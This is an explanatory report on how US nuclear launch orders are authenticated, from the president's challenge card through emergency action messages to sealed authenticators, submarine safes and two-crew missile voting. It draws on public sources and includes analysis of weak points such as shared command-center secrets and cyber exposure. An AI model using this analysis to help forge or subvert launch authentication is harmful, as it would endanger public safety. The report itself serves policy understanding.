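# How nuclear launch orders are authenticated, and whether the checks stay independent under automation

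## What is a nuclear launch order, and what has to be proved about it?

A nuclear launch order is an instruction from a head of state to use nuclear weapons. It passes through several people before a missile launches or a bomber takes off, and most of them never speak to the person who gave it. Each has to decide whether the order is genuine, using the message itself, codes they already hold and whatever else they can find out in the time available. Most of the public record on how they do this concerns the United States, and even there it is patchy. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) warned senators that the system depends on "crucial details that are hard for outsiders to assess with confidence".

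Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power that specialists call sole authority. The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement. *All the King's Weapons*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the written policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

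### The path of an order

The president gives the decision to a command center, normally the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, which issues the order. An officer there confirms the president's identity using a card that the president or an aide carries. Staff then turn the decision into an emergency action message (EAM), the short coded message that takes a US nuclear order to the forces. Knight-Boyle reports that it is only about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time and further codes. Crews in missile launch centers, submarines and bombers receive the message, check it against codes in their own safes and carry out the order. The NMCC might need one minute to send the message. Land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the message arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile in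 flight.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the military command responsible for the nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the wider set of people, procedures and equipment that warns the president of an attack and carries the president's orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

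Public accounts differ on which center sends the EAM. Knight-Boyle says the NMCC does, and *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, describes a path from the president to the NMCC and then to the weapons. But Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, say STRATCOM's own operations center provides EAMs to silos, bombers and submarines. Both accounts may be right, because the system keeps several posts able to do the same work, including aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys the centers on the ground. A genuine order could therefore reach a crew from more than one place, so knowing where an order came from is not enough to establish whether it is real.

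### Three things that people call "nuclear codes"

The phrase "the nuclear codes" combines three kinds of secret that serve different purposes. News stories often say the president holds these codes, which Knight-Boyle calls a common misconception. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), an essay on the control of nuclear weapons during a limited war, describes all three kinds of secret.

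- **Proof of who is ordering.** The president's authentication card, nicknamed the biscuit, lets the command center confirm that the caller is the president. It unlocks nothing.
- **Proof that a message is genuine.** An authenticator is a secret code, known in advance to both ends, whose presence in a message counts as proof of its source. Launch crews keep theirs on sealed cards and compare them with the codes in the EAM.
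- **Codes that unlock weapons.** An enabling code releases a weapon or launcher. The best-known device of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters the right code.

Official documents distinguish authentication from unlocking. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that his institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction sets out the steps between sending a message and releasing a weapon, and lists "authentication and verification procedures" and permissive action link operations as separate items.

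The difference matters in practice because a crew can hold an enabling code when no valid order exists. Blair and colleagues worry about this happening just after a limited strike. The president might have released more unlock codes than the strike needed, in case contact was lost, and those codes would still work after the president had decided to stop. Replacing them takes about a day at a missile base and longer for submarines at sea. Conversely, submarine crews had the technical ability for decades to launch while cut off from their commanders. They lost it entirely only in 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles. Until then, preventing an unauthorized launch depended more on the checks on the message.

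### What a recipient would want to know

An officer with a launch order in hand would want to be sure of five things.

1. **Source.** The order came from the person entitled to give it.
2. **Integrity.** Nobody altered it on the way, and no fault garbled it.
3. **Freshness.** It is a new order and not an old message repeated.
4. **Meaning.** It states what the president actually decided.
5. **Facts.** The decision rests on a true account of what is happening.

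Most authenticators check an order's source, but they check its freshness and integrity only under certain conditions. A code protects freshness if it can be used only once. It protects integrity only if it is tied to the rest of the text, since otherwise a real code could accompany altered instructions. The Department of Defense states that NC3 "assures the integrity of transmitted information" but does not explain how.

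A valid code does not prove that the order matches what the president meant. If staff at a command center misheard the president and encoded the wrong plan, the authenticator would still match.

The military checks the facts behind an order differently, before any order exists. It looks for agreement between two warning sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. This lowers the risk of a false alarm but doesn't remove it. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that in early warning "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

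Whether an order is lawful also depends on meaning and facts. The law of armed conflict requires a strike to be proportionate to its purpose. Weaver gave an extreme example in which killing 7 million Russian civilians might count as proportionate if someone could demonstrate that it would save 170 million American ones. Even perfect authentication of the order would not demonstrate that.

### Confirming by another route

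Out-of-band authentication means confirming a message through a channel or secret separate from the one that delivered it. Banks do this with call-backs. When a clerk receives an email, apparently from a customer, asking for a large payment to a new account, the clerk phones the customer on the number already on file before paying. A thief who has taken over the customer's email would also need to control the customer's phone. If the clerk calls a number given in the email, the call adds little protection, because whoever wrote the email chose that number.

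The US government's current rules for online identity, set out in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a narrower definition. They define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device, under the user's control, that can communicate securely with the verifier over an independent "secondary channel". The verifier generates a short-lived secret and sends it over one channel, and the user returns it over the other. The verifier may accept each secret only once and must reject it after ten minutes. NIST calls the single-use rule replay resistance, and it meets the freshness requirement in the list above. Text messages and voice calls can qualify, but email cannot, partly because a stolen password may be enough to read it.

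The paper codes in the nuclear system don't meet that standard. The president's card is closer to what NIST calls a look-up secret, a stored set of codes from which the user supplies the one requested. A crew's sealed authenticator fits only the broader definition, because the crew doesn't call anyone and relies instead on a secret that arrived earlier than the message and by a different route.

NIST's condition on independence is still instructive here. It allows both channels to end at the same device only if the device leaks nothing from one to the other without the user taking part. Any automation of NC3 raises a similar question. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has declared that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities".

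The other concerns attention. NIST used to accept a method in which the user compared two codes and pressed a button to approve a request. It withdrew the method because people approved requests without comparing the codes, sometimes just to stop a stream of them. Launch crews also compare codes, but they follow strict procedures and, on land, work in pairs, so the finding probably applies to them only loosely. Even so, their check also depends on someone comparing the codes carefully.

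### Always and never

More checks are not obviously better, because nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. Feaver explains that "always" matters for deterrence, because an adversary that believed a clever first strike could leave the US arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. "Never" matters because a single unauthorized detonation might set off an exchange that nobody could stop.

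Measures that serve one half tend to weaken the other. Feaver's example is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons, which makes the force harder to paralyze but raises the risk that someone uses a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle. President Eisenhower accepted that risk in the late 1950s, when warning was poor and communications were slow, and allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Later presidents cut these permissions back, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

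Each extra code or confirmation makes it more likely that a false order will be stopped, but also that a genuine one will be. A garbled character or an official who doesn't answer the phone could stop an order that the president really gave.

Some of the "always" half can be measured. The instruction that Hayes analyzes requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid EAM and then complete every necessary step within the time limit. It also rates the radio link between airborne launch-control aircraft and missile launch facilities, with 99 percent connectivity satisfactory and anything under 96 percent unacceptable. The probability that a weapon reaches its target is a separate figure, calculated on the assumption that the order is valid and correctly issued. Hayes argues that such numbers may give commanders false confidence, and he seems right, because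 they measure how well the system obeys an order but give almost no information about whether it should have obeyed.

### Who wakes whom

Which of the five proofs is hardest to obtain depends on who starts the conversation. FAS, following Feaver, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military.

When the military wakes the president, it is responding to a warning of attack. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches almost at once, and teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judge how reliable the data are. If the threat looks real, the NMCC has the White House Military Office connect the president to a secure conference. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, so some analysts estimate that the president would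 have less than ten minutes to decide. The president still has to prove his or her identity, but because the military placed the call, the main worry is probably whether the warning is correct. Ground radars, which could confirm the satellite data, might not pick up the missiles until about ten minutes after launch, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a strike before they do.

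When the president contacts the military first, there is no such deadline. The officers who take the call can ask questions and bring in senior advisers. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center, "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He would have looked for an "entering argument", a crisis or war that would explain the request. Proving the caller's identity and confirming what the president means both matter much more in this case. Kehler and Weaver both consider an order out of the blue extremely unlikely. Weaver is more concerned about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when an entering argument already exists and the request would surprise nobody.

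Launch crews have no way to tell these cases apart. The procedure for sending the order is much the same in both, and Knight-Boyle concludes that officers in an underground launch center would have effectively no context for the message and no basis for judging whether it was lawful. Anyone who questions whether the order is lawful therefore has to do so before the command center sends it.

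## How does a president prove who is giving the order?

A president proves his or her identity by answering a challenge. An officer at the command center reads out some characters over a secure line, the president answers with characters from the authentication card, and the officer checks the answer. The exchange takes seconds. Every code that launch crews check later comes from the command centers, so according to public descriptions, this exchange is the only formal test of whether the order came from the president.

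The government has not published the procedure. At a 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, General Kehler told senators there were limits on what he could discuss, "even if some aspects of this matter are discussed openly by others" (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Most of what outsiders know comes from former officials and from researchers who interviewed them, and some comes from memoirs that deserve less trust.

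### The challenge and the reply

Officials use an emergency conference call to assess a possible attack. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, they turn the call into a nuclear decision conference, in which they help the president choose an order, then authenticate it and pass it on. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the NMCC's deputy director of operations starts and runs the decision conference. Its existence is one of the few details with official backing, because General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it in a 2021 memo to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the memo, the chairman would join the conference to authenticate the order and to make sure that the president was "fully informed" about what a launch would mean.

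Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent years studying command and control, gives the fullest account of what happens next. According to his *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), staff at the NMCC listen to the discussion and start preparing a launch order as they hear which way it is going. When the president announces a choice, they ask for proof of identity. According to Blair and colleagues, a duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president then cracks open the card and gives the matching response. The officer takes a match as proof that the speaker is the president or the next survivor in the chain of command.

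Accounts differ on the order of the steps. In Blair's, the president chooses a strike option first and authenticates afterwards. The Congressional Research Service puts identification first, as does Stephen Schwartz, a fellow at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who described the exchange to the defense news site C4ISRNET. If the check comes first, the officers have to assume that the same person is still speaking when the choice follows. If it comes last, the president has already stated a decision before replying. No account describes a reply that varies with the strike option, so in either order the card identifies the speaker but doesn't confirm that the officer heard the right plan.

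The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US codes and signals intelligence, makes the president's codes. Knight-Boyle reports that a machine there generates a random code every day and that the president's card is plastic and about the size of an index card. Several writers agree about the NSA, though they may be relying on one another. C4ISRNET also confuses the president's card with the sealed authenticators that launch crews hold. In Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010), the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis explains that the two must carry different codes because otherwise a local commander could compromise the whole authorization system just by opening a sealed card.

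Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* gives "Tango Delta", the letters T and D in the military phonetic alphabet, as an example of a challenge. Blair and colleagues describe the challenge only as a sequence of letters, and Schwartz calls it an alphanumeric code, so the two-letter length is probably best treated as an illustration.

The other detail in the story is that the card carries dummy codes alongside the real one, and the president has to remember which to read. Knight-Boyle, Blair and the Congressional Research Service all describe the card without mentioning dummies. If the story were true, a thief with the card would still need to know which code was real. Without dummies, anyone holding the card can give the right reply.

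### What the briefcase contains

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase commonly called the football. Its official name is the Presidential Emergency Satchel, according to the Associated Press' *You always hear about the nuclear football. Here's the behind-the-scenes story*. Knight-Boyle describes it as an aluminum-plated leather case weighing about 40 pounds. It holds the "black book" of prepared strike options. President Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut them down to a list that one of President Clinton's aides compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

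Some presidents leave the authentication card in the briefcase and others carry it themselves. If it is in the briefcase, a president who loses contact with the aide loses both the plans and the proof of identity. A card the president carries goes wherever the president's clothes go, which has caused trouble at least once.

Sources disagree on whether the case also holds communications equipment. The Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle say it does, but a photo caption in Blair's article describes the contents as war plans and options, "not communications gear". Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the "Football" That Follows the President Everywhere* quotes a 1965 memo by a senior defense official whose task was to make the case lighter. He thought the military could find couriers able to carry "an additional pound or two of paper". That suggests the case was full of documents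 then, though its contents may well have changed since. If the case has no communications equipment, the president has to reply over whatever secure line is nearby. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the White House bunker, the presidential aircraft and the motorcade each have one.

Besides launch materials, the case has held draft emergency decrees that would have given the federal government sweeping powers, according to declassified records published in the National Security Archive's *The Presidential "Football" From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023). Officials at the time called the drafts "badly out of date" and of "doubtful legality".

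There is more than one briefcase. Burr (2025), an analyst at the same archive, writes that a Coast Guard officer carried one down a staircase behind Vice President Mike Pence as Pence escaped the mob in the Capitol on January 6, 2021. C4ISRNET reports that there are three, the last for the designated survivor, an official who stays away from major gatherings in case an attack kills everyone else in line for the presidency. Spare cases help if the president dies, but the officers at the NMCC then need to know who has authority. Robert "Buzz" Patterson, who carried the case for Clinton, told C4ISRNET that he once discussed this with one of Vice President Al Gore's aides. Clinton had badly injured his knee, and Patterson thought Gore would have to take over if doctors put the president under anesthesia, but the question didn't arise.

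Burr said in an interview carried by Newsday that the government has declassified only "a smattering" of information about the briefcase, and that censors heavily redacted even the few relevant documents from the 1960s.

### Lost cards

Carter is rumored to have sent his authentication card to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket. Knight-Boyle and Lewis both repeat the story without vouching for it. Lewis warns that much of what the public knows about authorization comes from sensational books, starting with *Breaking Cover* in 1980.

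Ronald Reagan's case is better documented. After a gunman shot him in 1981, Reagan was separated from his military aide, and hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with the card still in his pants. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can, while C4ISRNET reports that it went into a hospital bag. Either way, for a while the president had neither the card nor the briefcase and was in no condition to use them.

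Accounts of Clinton's lost card conflict. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs for much of Clinton's presidency, wrote in his memoir that the codes were missing for months around 2000, and he blamed an aide. Patterson says the loss was discovered in January 1998, on the morning the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke, and that Clinton himself confessed to losing the card. According to Patterson, Clinton couldn't remember where he had last seen it, thought that might have been three or four months earlier, and never got it back.

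Lewis found reasons to doubt both men. Patterson claims he was in the Oval Office at seven that morning, but Clinton's released schedule shows no meeting before nine, although officials had removed much of it. Patterson may have heard the story from someone else, or Shelton may have the date wrong. The loss probably happened, since both men worked close to the president and remember a card missing for months, but its date and who was at fault remain unsettled.

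Either version is hard to reconcile with a daily code. If the NSA changed the code every day in the 1990s, a missing card would have become useless almost at once, and Clinton would have needed a new one the next morning. Perhaps the codes changed less often then, in which case a stranger could have held a valid card for some time. Or the aides may have received the replacements, so the president could probably still have authenticated an order if the aide was nearby.

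### Would a missing card have stopped a launch?

Shelton called the loss of the president's card "a gargantuan deal" because the United States would have been unable to retaliate, and he described using nuclear weapons without the codes as "impossible". Lewis replied that Shelton had confused authority with ability. The card only helps a president convince other people that an order is legitimate. In Lewis's view, losing it would therefore not physically prevent a strike, and a group of senior officials could even order one without the president. They would be exceeding their authority, and he considers a conspiracy on that scale virtually unthinkable.

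Blair's account supports this. He writes that the Pentagon and alternate command centers such as STRATCOM hold every code in a launch order, and that crews whose codes match assume the order began with the president. Knight-Boyle provides historical support, describing standing orders, code-named Furtherance, that from 1957 to 1968 provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Carrying out these orders did not require a living president or his card. President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders in October 1968, and he did.

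Having the card doesn't let a president launch alone, either. Air University's *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* points out that a president whose advisers opposed an attack could not physically carry it out.

Lewis still grants Shelton's point that without the president's code, it would be very hard to convince the next people in the chain that the order was lawful. The NSA can replace a compromised code, but that is little help to a president with less than ten minutes to decide. Persuading a skeptical duty officer could use up most of that time. Public sources do not explain what the NMCC would do if everyone on the call recognized the president's voice but the president had no card.

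### Does the defense secretary have to confirm the order?

The better evidence is that the defense secretary may confirm that a launch order came from the president but doesn't have to, though popular accounts often say otherwise. A 2024 Congressional Research Service primer says the secretary would "possibly" confirm the order's source, and that an officer in the National Military Command Center could do so instead. In Blair's account, the secretary gives advice if asked and does not confirm the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists also places the secretary outside the decision chain, with no ability to stop an order. Among the popular accounts, *The President's Weapon* says another official in the room, probably the defense secretary, must affirm that the person using the code is the president.

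Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, traced the confusion about the defense secretary's role to a Pentagon directive whose public version dates from 1974. The directive defined the "National Command Authorities" as the president and the defense secretary, and ran the chain of command through both. Blair told Wellerstein that the directive's main purpose was to fix neglected command centers and communications, and that insiders regarded the secretary as just an adviser. Wellerstein, a historian, wanted documentary evidence and found it in Air Force doctrine from 2015. In that doctrine, the president's order goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the military commanders, and the secretary is not mentioned. William Perry, a former defense secretary, also told Wellerstein and his colleagues that the secretary was not in the chain of command.

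In testimony published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019), Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, described a different chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary to the STRATCOM commander and leaves out the chairman. He and Perry can't both be right about the chain. But being in it doesn't necessarily give the secretary a duty to verify the president's identity, and McKeon didn't claim that the secretary had one. In his account, the secretary passes on the president's wishes and can't veto them. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander refused an order as illegal, McKeon supposed that the president would tell the secretary to order the commander to comply and, if that failed, would need a new secretary or a new commander.

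The Congressional Research Service's "possibly" deserves some caution. Wellerstein believes that its primer draws entirely on open publications, so the word may just reflect disagreements among them. A proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, which Blair discusses, is stronger evidence. It would require the secretary to confirm that any order for the first use of nuclear weapons came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that the order was legal. There would be little reason to propose this if the secretary already had to confirm orders. Blair liked the idea partly because of the danger of "cyber intrusion generating deceptive presidential commands and authentications".

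At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall observed that the president is the only person in the nuclear chain who may act alone. He asked whether someone else, such as the vice president, should also have to approve a first strike. McKeon doubted that diluting the president's authority this way would be wise.

### What a correct reply proves

A correct reply proves only that the person replying knows what is on the card. The officer infers that this person is the president because the card is supposed to stay with the president or the aide. The inference is usually sound but not certain, because the card can go missing. Reagan's ended up in the trash, and Clinton's apparently disappeared for months.

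Authentication does not assess the president's state of mind. The military continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for reliability, but the president is exempt, according to Schwartz. Milley told senators in 2021 that he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the president", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control*. Patterson privately decided that he would not take part if a president seemed "nuts", but this was a personal decision, not a procedure. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order was legal, considered and sane. According to Wellerstein, Hering kept asking and the Air Force forced him out.

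Authentication would not reveal coercion either, because a president reading the card under threat would give the same correct answer. None of these accounts mentions a duress signal, but one may exist, since there would be an obvious reason to keep it secret.

The card also cannot show that the president has the facts right. Commanders may ask questions, but the main safeguard is the conference itself, and Blair's evidence suggests that it is unreliable. He reports that in some high-threat situations the STRATCOM commander might have as little as 30 seconds to brief the president, who would then have six minutes or less to decide. He also reports that over the previous decade, in exercises and in real alerts over foreign missile launches, key advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone with the STRATCOM commander.

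## How do launch crews check the message they receive?

To check an EAM, a launch crew opens a sealed card, and two people compare the code on it by eye with a code in the message. If the codes match, the crew treats the order as genuine and prepares to launch. This check does not use the president's authentication card, so a match is evidence that a command center wrote the order, but not that the president gave it.

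### What the message contains

An EAM is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the time to launch, authenticators, and enabling codes for the missiles and warheads. Knight-Boyle takes the length and this list from a graphic that Bloomberg published in January 2017. Both are plausible, but they come from journalism, not an official description.

The order can be that short because planners work out the targets in advance, so the message only has to identify the plan. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean. To change their targets, missile crews type the plan's number into their launch computers, which then aim the missiles.

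An EAM therefore carries both the proof that it is genuine and the codes that let a crew act on it. Banks often post a new card and its PIN separately, so that a thief who steals one envelope has only half of what is needed. An EAM delivers the proof and the codes together, presumably to save time, while the crew's sealed card arrives by a different route.

The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyzes divides the crew's work into stages: receipt, decoding, validating, authentication and verification, and finally permissive action link operations. Validating probably means checking that the message is complete and in the right format. If so, a garbled message would fail before anyone opened a card. The instruction also calls for every missile flight test to begin with an exercise EAM where feasible, so that the test covers the crew as well as the missile. The military keeps the results secret,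 and outsiders don't know how often crews make mistakes.

### The sealed cards

The cards are part of the military's Sealed Authenticator System, and crews call them cookies. Douglas Waller describes how the system works in *Big Red*, a book about three months aboard a Trident missile submarine. Jeffrey Lewis quotes the passage in a post for Arms Control Wonk.

According to Waller, a computer at the NSA generates a random string of letters and numbers. A machine stamps the string on two plastic cards and seals each in metal foil, so that nobody sees the code before the cards are opened. One card goes to the submarine and the other to STRATCOM. To order a launch, STRATCOM's officers open their card and copy its code into the EAM. The captain then opens the submarine's card and compares its code with the one in the message.

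This keeps the code secret even from the people who guard it. Officers can't reveal a code they have never seen, whether by accident, for money or under threat. Someone could still steal a card or open it early, but an inspection could then find the card missing or the foil broken.

Opening a card also uses it up. As long as crews never accept a code from an already opened card, an old order can't pass as a new one. Crews therefore need several cards and a way to know which one to open. *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures* (DeCosta and Federico, 2016) describes what the two men remember from their military service. Federico, a retired Army warrant officer, recalls that in Europe the unit knew from the characters in the message which card, or "cookie", to use.

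Waller's description of twin cards is probably simplified. A 150-character message is too short to include a separate code for every submarine and missile crew, so either many crews hold copies of the same card or the command centers send different messages to different forces. If several command centers hold every code in a launch order, as Blair wrote, the sending end must also have more than one copy. Each extra copy has to be guarded, but none of these accounts gives the number of copies.

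### Why crews cannot check the president

Crews can't check the president's identity because their cards don't carry the president's code. Lewis saw a security risk in sharing one code. It would also be impractical if the president's code does change every day, because a submarine that stays at sea for weeks would need a separate card for each day of its patrol.

Authentication happens twice, using different secrets. Rear Admiral Andy Lennon described both stages in CBS News' *The New Cold War* (2016). He would have taken command from an aircraft if an attack had destroyed STRATCOM's headquarters before its commander could escape. His staff would first authenticate the president over a voice link, and then send the order to the missiles, submarines and bombers.

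Crews therefore verify the command center, not the president. If an officer at the command center mistook an impostor for the president, the crews' cards would still match, because the command center would add its own genuine codes to the order. The president also can't bypass the command center. If the president reached a submarine captain directly and read out the entire authentication card, the captain would have nothing to compare it with.

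Official descriptions sometimes blur the distinction. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese reports that the NSA and STRATCOM provide the codes to enable and launch a Minuteman missile "to the president and to missileers". Read literally, this means the president holds enabling codes, which Knight-Boyle and Lewis both deny. Wiese was probably describing all the codes together.

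### Submarines

On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the fire-control key. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch then requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. When CBS News filmed a drill on the USS Kentucky, the crew needed several keys from different safes. Two sailors carried one of the keys to the captain, and both had to hold it. During a drill on the USS Pennsylvania, PBS NewsHour saw the weapons officer holding the firing trigger.

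The crew kept the key that the two sailors carried in a safe, and Commander Brian Freck, the Kentucky's captain, told CBS that nobody on board had the combination. The combination arrives with the launch order. Freck also regarded it as a check on the order, calling it "my way of knowing that the president has ordered the launch".

He has a point, because someone who sent a false order would be unlikely to know a combination that even the crew doesn't know. But the combination proves only that the sender knows it. According to Lewis, STRATCOM holds it, so Freck's evidence, like the sealed card, is evidence of access to a command center's secrets. The two checks also aren't fully independent. A leak of either the combination or the card's code wouldn't reveal the other, but STRATCOM keeps both, and both reach the submarine in one message. Anyone with access to everything STRATCOM needs to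 write an order could pass both checks.

#### The FARR review

Trident captains used to have access to the combination. That changed after the Failsafe and Risk Reduction (FARR) review, which Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up and which reported in 1992 under Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers the parts that the government has released. According to the summary, the review committee had to judge how well the command system met the always/never requirement, which it called "assure/assure-against". It also considered whether to put coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea and whether to fit weapons with devices to destroy them after launch.

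Lewis describes moving the combination to STRATCOM as one of the committee's major recommendations, but official documents use different language. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) recommended coded control devices for all nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, by 1997, and better locking devices for Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers. The department's annual report the following year (Department of Defense, 1995) again gave 1997 as the completion date for the "Trident Coded Control Device". It distinguished such "system-level" devices from permissive action links, so the Trident device seems to lock the launch system rather than the individual warheads.

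The safe on the Kentucky may be that device or part of it, since it does the same job and STRATCOM holds the combination. This is an inference from these sources, though, and NTI reports that the committee's technology group considered electronic locks. The completion date is also slightly uncertain, because the two Pentagon documents give 1997 as a target, while NTI, using secondary sources, says the work ended in 1996 or 1997.

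Keeping the combination ashore makes the crew's check of the message less critical. A crew that mistakenly accepted a false order still couldn't open the safe unless the order contained the right combination. The change weakens the "always" side, since a captain cut off from commanders can no longer launch. The committee may have found this easier to accept because, as NTI notes, it believed that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. Lewis thinks the balance still favors "always", since STRATCOM can supply the combination and the president doesn't have to be the only person who knows it.

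Much of the review remains secret, so the public can't check the Department of Defense's 1995 statement that it had carried out the vast majority of the recommendations or was well on the way to doing so. The committee's study group identified five options for destroying weapons after launch, but NTI found little public information about what happened to them. Destroying the missile in flight would be the only remedy for a launch on a mistaken order. NTI also found a public statement indicating that the Pentagon had taken steps to clarify its EAM procedures, which suggests that someone thought the old ones were unclear.

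In a passage that Lewis quotes, the committee called "loyal and capable personnel" the most important layer of protection, ahead of locks.

### Land-based missiles

Five two-officer crews, each in a separate underground launch center, share control of each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, each crew receives the EAM, authenticates it and enters the number of the strike plan. The crew then uses the codes in the message to unlock the missiles, a step that an officer in Wiese's article compares to cocking a pistol. At the launch time, the two officers turn their keys together, which sends the missiles one "vote" to launch. Votes from two different crews are enough to launch the missiles.

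The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a Cold War launch center that is now part of a historic site. An alarm sounded and the officers heard a coded message over a speaker. After verifying it, they took two launch keys from a small red safe. The commander called out each character of the code and the deputy repeated it, which helped catch misheard letters. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both keys. The sequence took less than five minutes.

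The voting system serves both halves of the always/never requirement. Major Christopher Picinni, who controlled codes for a missile wing in Wyoming, told Wiese that it prevents one crew from "going rogue". It also lets several crews override a crew that tries to block an authorized launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six of a squadron's ten officers could refuse the order and the launch would still go ahead.

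Voting helps protect against a false message that has the wrong code. Suppose, for illustration, that each crew has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to notice the error. If the crews make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of the five accept the message is about one in 100,000. But if the false message contains the right code, all five crews will find a match. Their five comparisons then give no more protection than one, because the crews all depend on the same secret, even though they sit in different places and read different copies of the message.

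A genuine order is much harder to stop by accident. Even if each crew had a one in ten chance of failing to carry it out, at least four of the five would have to fail to stop it, and the chance of that is about one in 2,000. The chance would be lower in practice because an airborne command post can also vote.

### Aircraft

Most of what is known about the check aboard aircraft comes from former service members' recollections, which may contain mistakes. Dan DeCosta, a retired Navy officer, was a mission commander on the P-3 Orion, a patrol plane that hunted submarines and could carry a nuclear depth bomb. In emails from 2014, published in *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures*, he describes a metal box locked with two padlocks. The navigator had the key to one and the co-pilot had the key to the other.

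Both men listened to special Air Force radio frequencies that carried groups of three or five letters at least every 15 minutes. A particular group meant that an authentication message would follow. The navigator then took the box to the cockpit, where they unlocked it together and removed two cards from separate compartments. They snapped each card in half to get the slip of paper inside. Each man wrote down the code from the radio and checked it himself. This is a better check than having one man read the code aloud while the other agrees, because both would have to make the same mistake for an error to go unnoticed. To arm the bomb, the pilot and the tactical coordinator then had to operate two switches about eight feet apart at the same time.

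DeCosta remembers that these messages almost always went out unencrypted, because the code groups meant nothing to an outsider. Knight-Boyle describes the modern EAM as encrypted. The practice may have changed, or one of them may be using "encrypted" more loosely.

He believed that Air Force bomber crews checked their codes in a similar way, but his own experience was on Navy patrol planes. He wrote the emails to settle an argument. On a visit to a former Nike anti-aircraft missile site, he had heard that a distant command center verified the codes and the launch crew simply obeyed its order to fire, which contradicted what the Navy had taught him.

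Federico's reply largely supported DeCosta. He remembered a safe with two locks at Army nuclear units in Europe. An officer opened one lock, a sergeant opened the other, and both compared the code in the message with the cookie. Federico and DeCosta served in different branches and remember different kinds of card, but they and Waller all describe a sealed code kept on site, which people compared with the message by eye.

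### Comparison by eye

Lewis thinks it makes sense for people to compare the codes, since a code programmed into a computer system would be vulnerable to hacking. He is right about the crew's copy, which is on a card in a safe with no network connection. An intruder who controlled every computer on a submarine would still not know what was on an unopened card, so could not forge a matching message.

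However, the code also exists outside the sealed card at times. A computer generates it and a machine prints it, so the check depends on NSA equipment either keeping no record of the code or storing it securely. In Waller's account, no person sees the code at this stage, but a computer could still keep a copy. The cards then have to travel to submarines, missile bases and command centers without anyone copying or replacing them. To send an order, someone at the command center has to put the code into an EAM. From then on the code is in electronic form, and the crew compares its card with characters that have passed through radios and other equipment.

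Some Air Force officers are confident that the missile fields are safe from hackers. Captain Tyler Remkus told Wiese that in most situations the launch centers and silos are "off the grid" and that "nobody could hack in". Picinni said that people who work with the codes call the age of the equipment "protection through antiquity". But a false order with a valid code would more likely start outside those fields, where people write orders or make codes. Knight-Boyle expects nuclear command systems to become more vulnerable to cyberattack as the military modernizes them.

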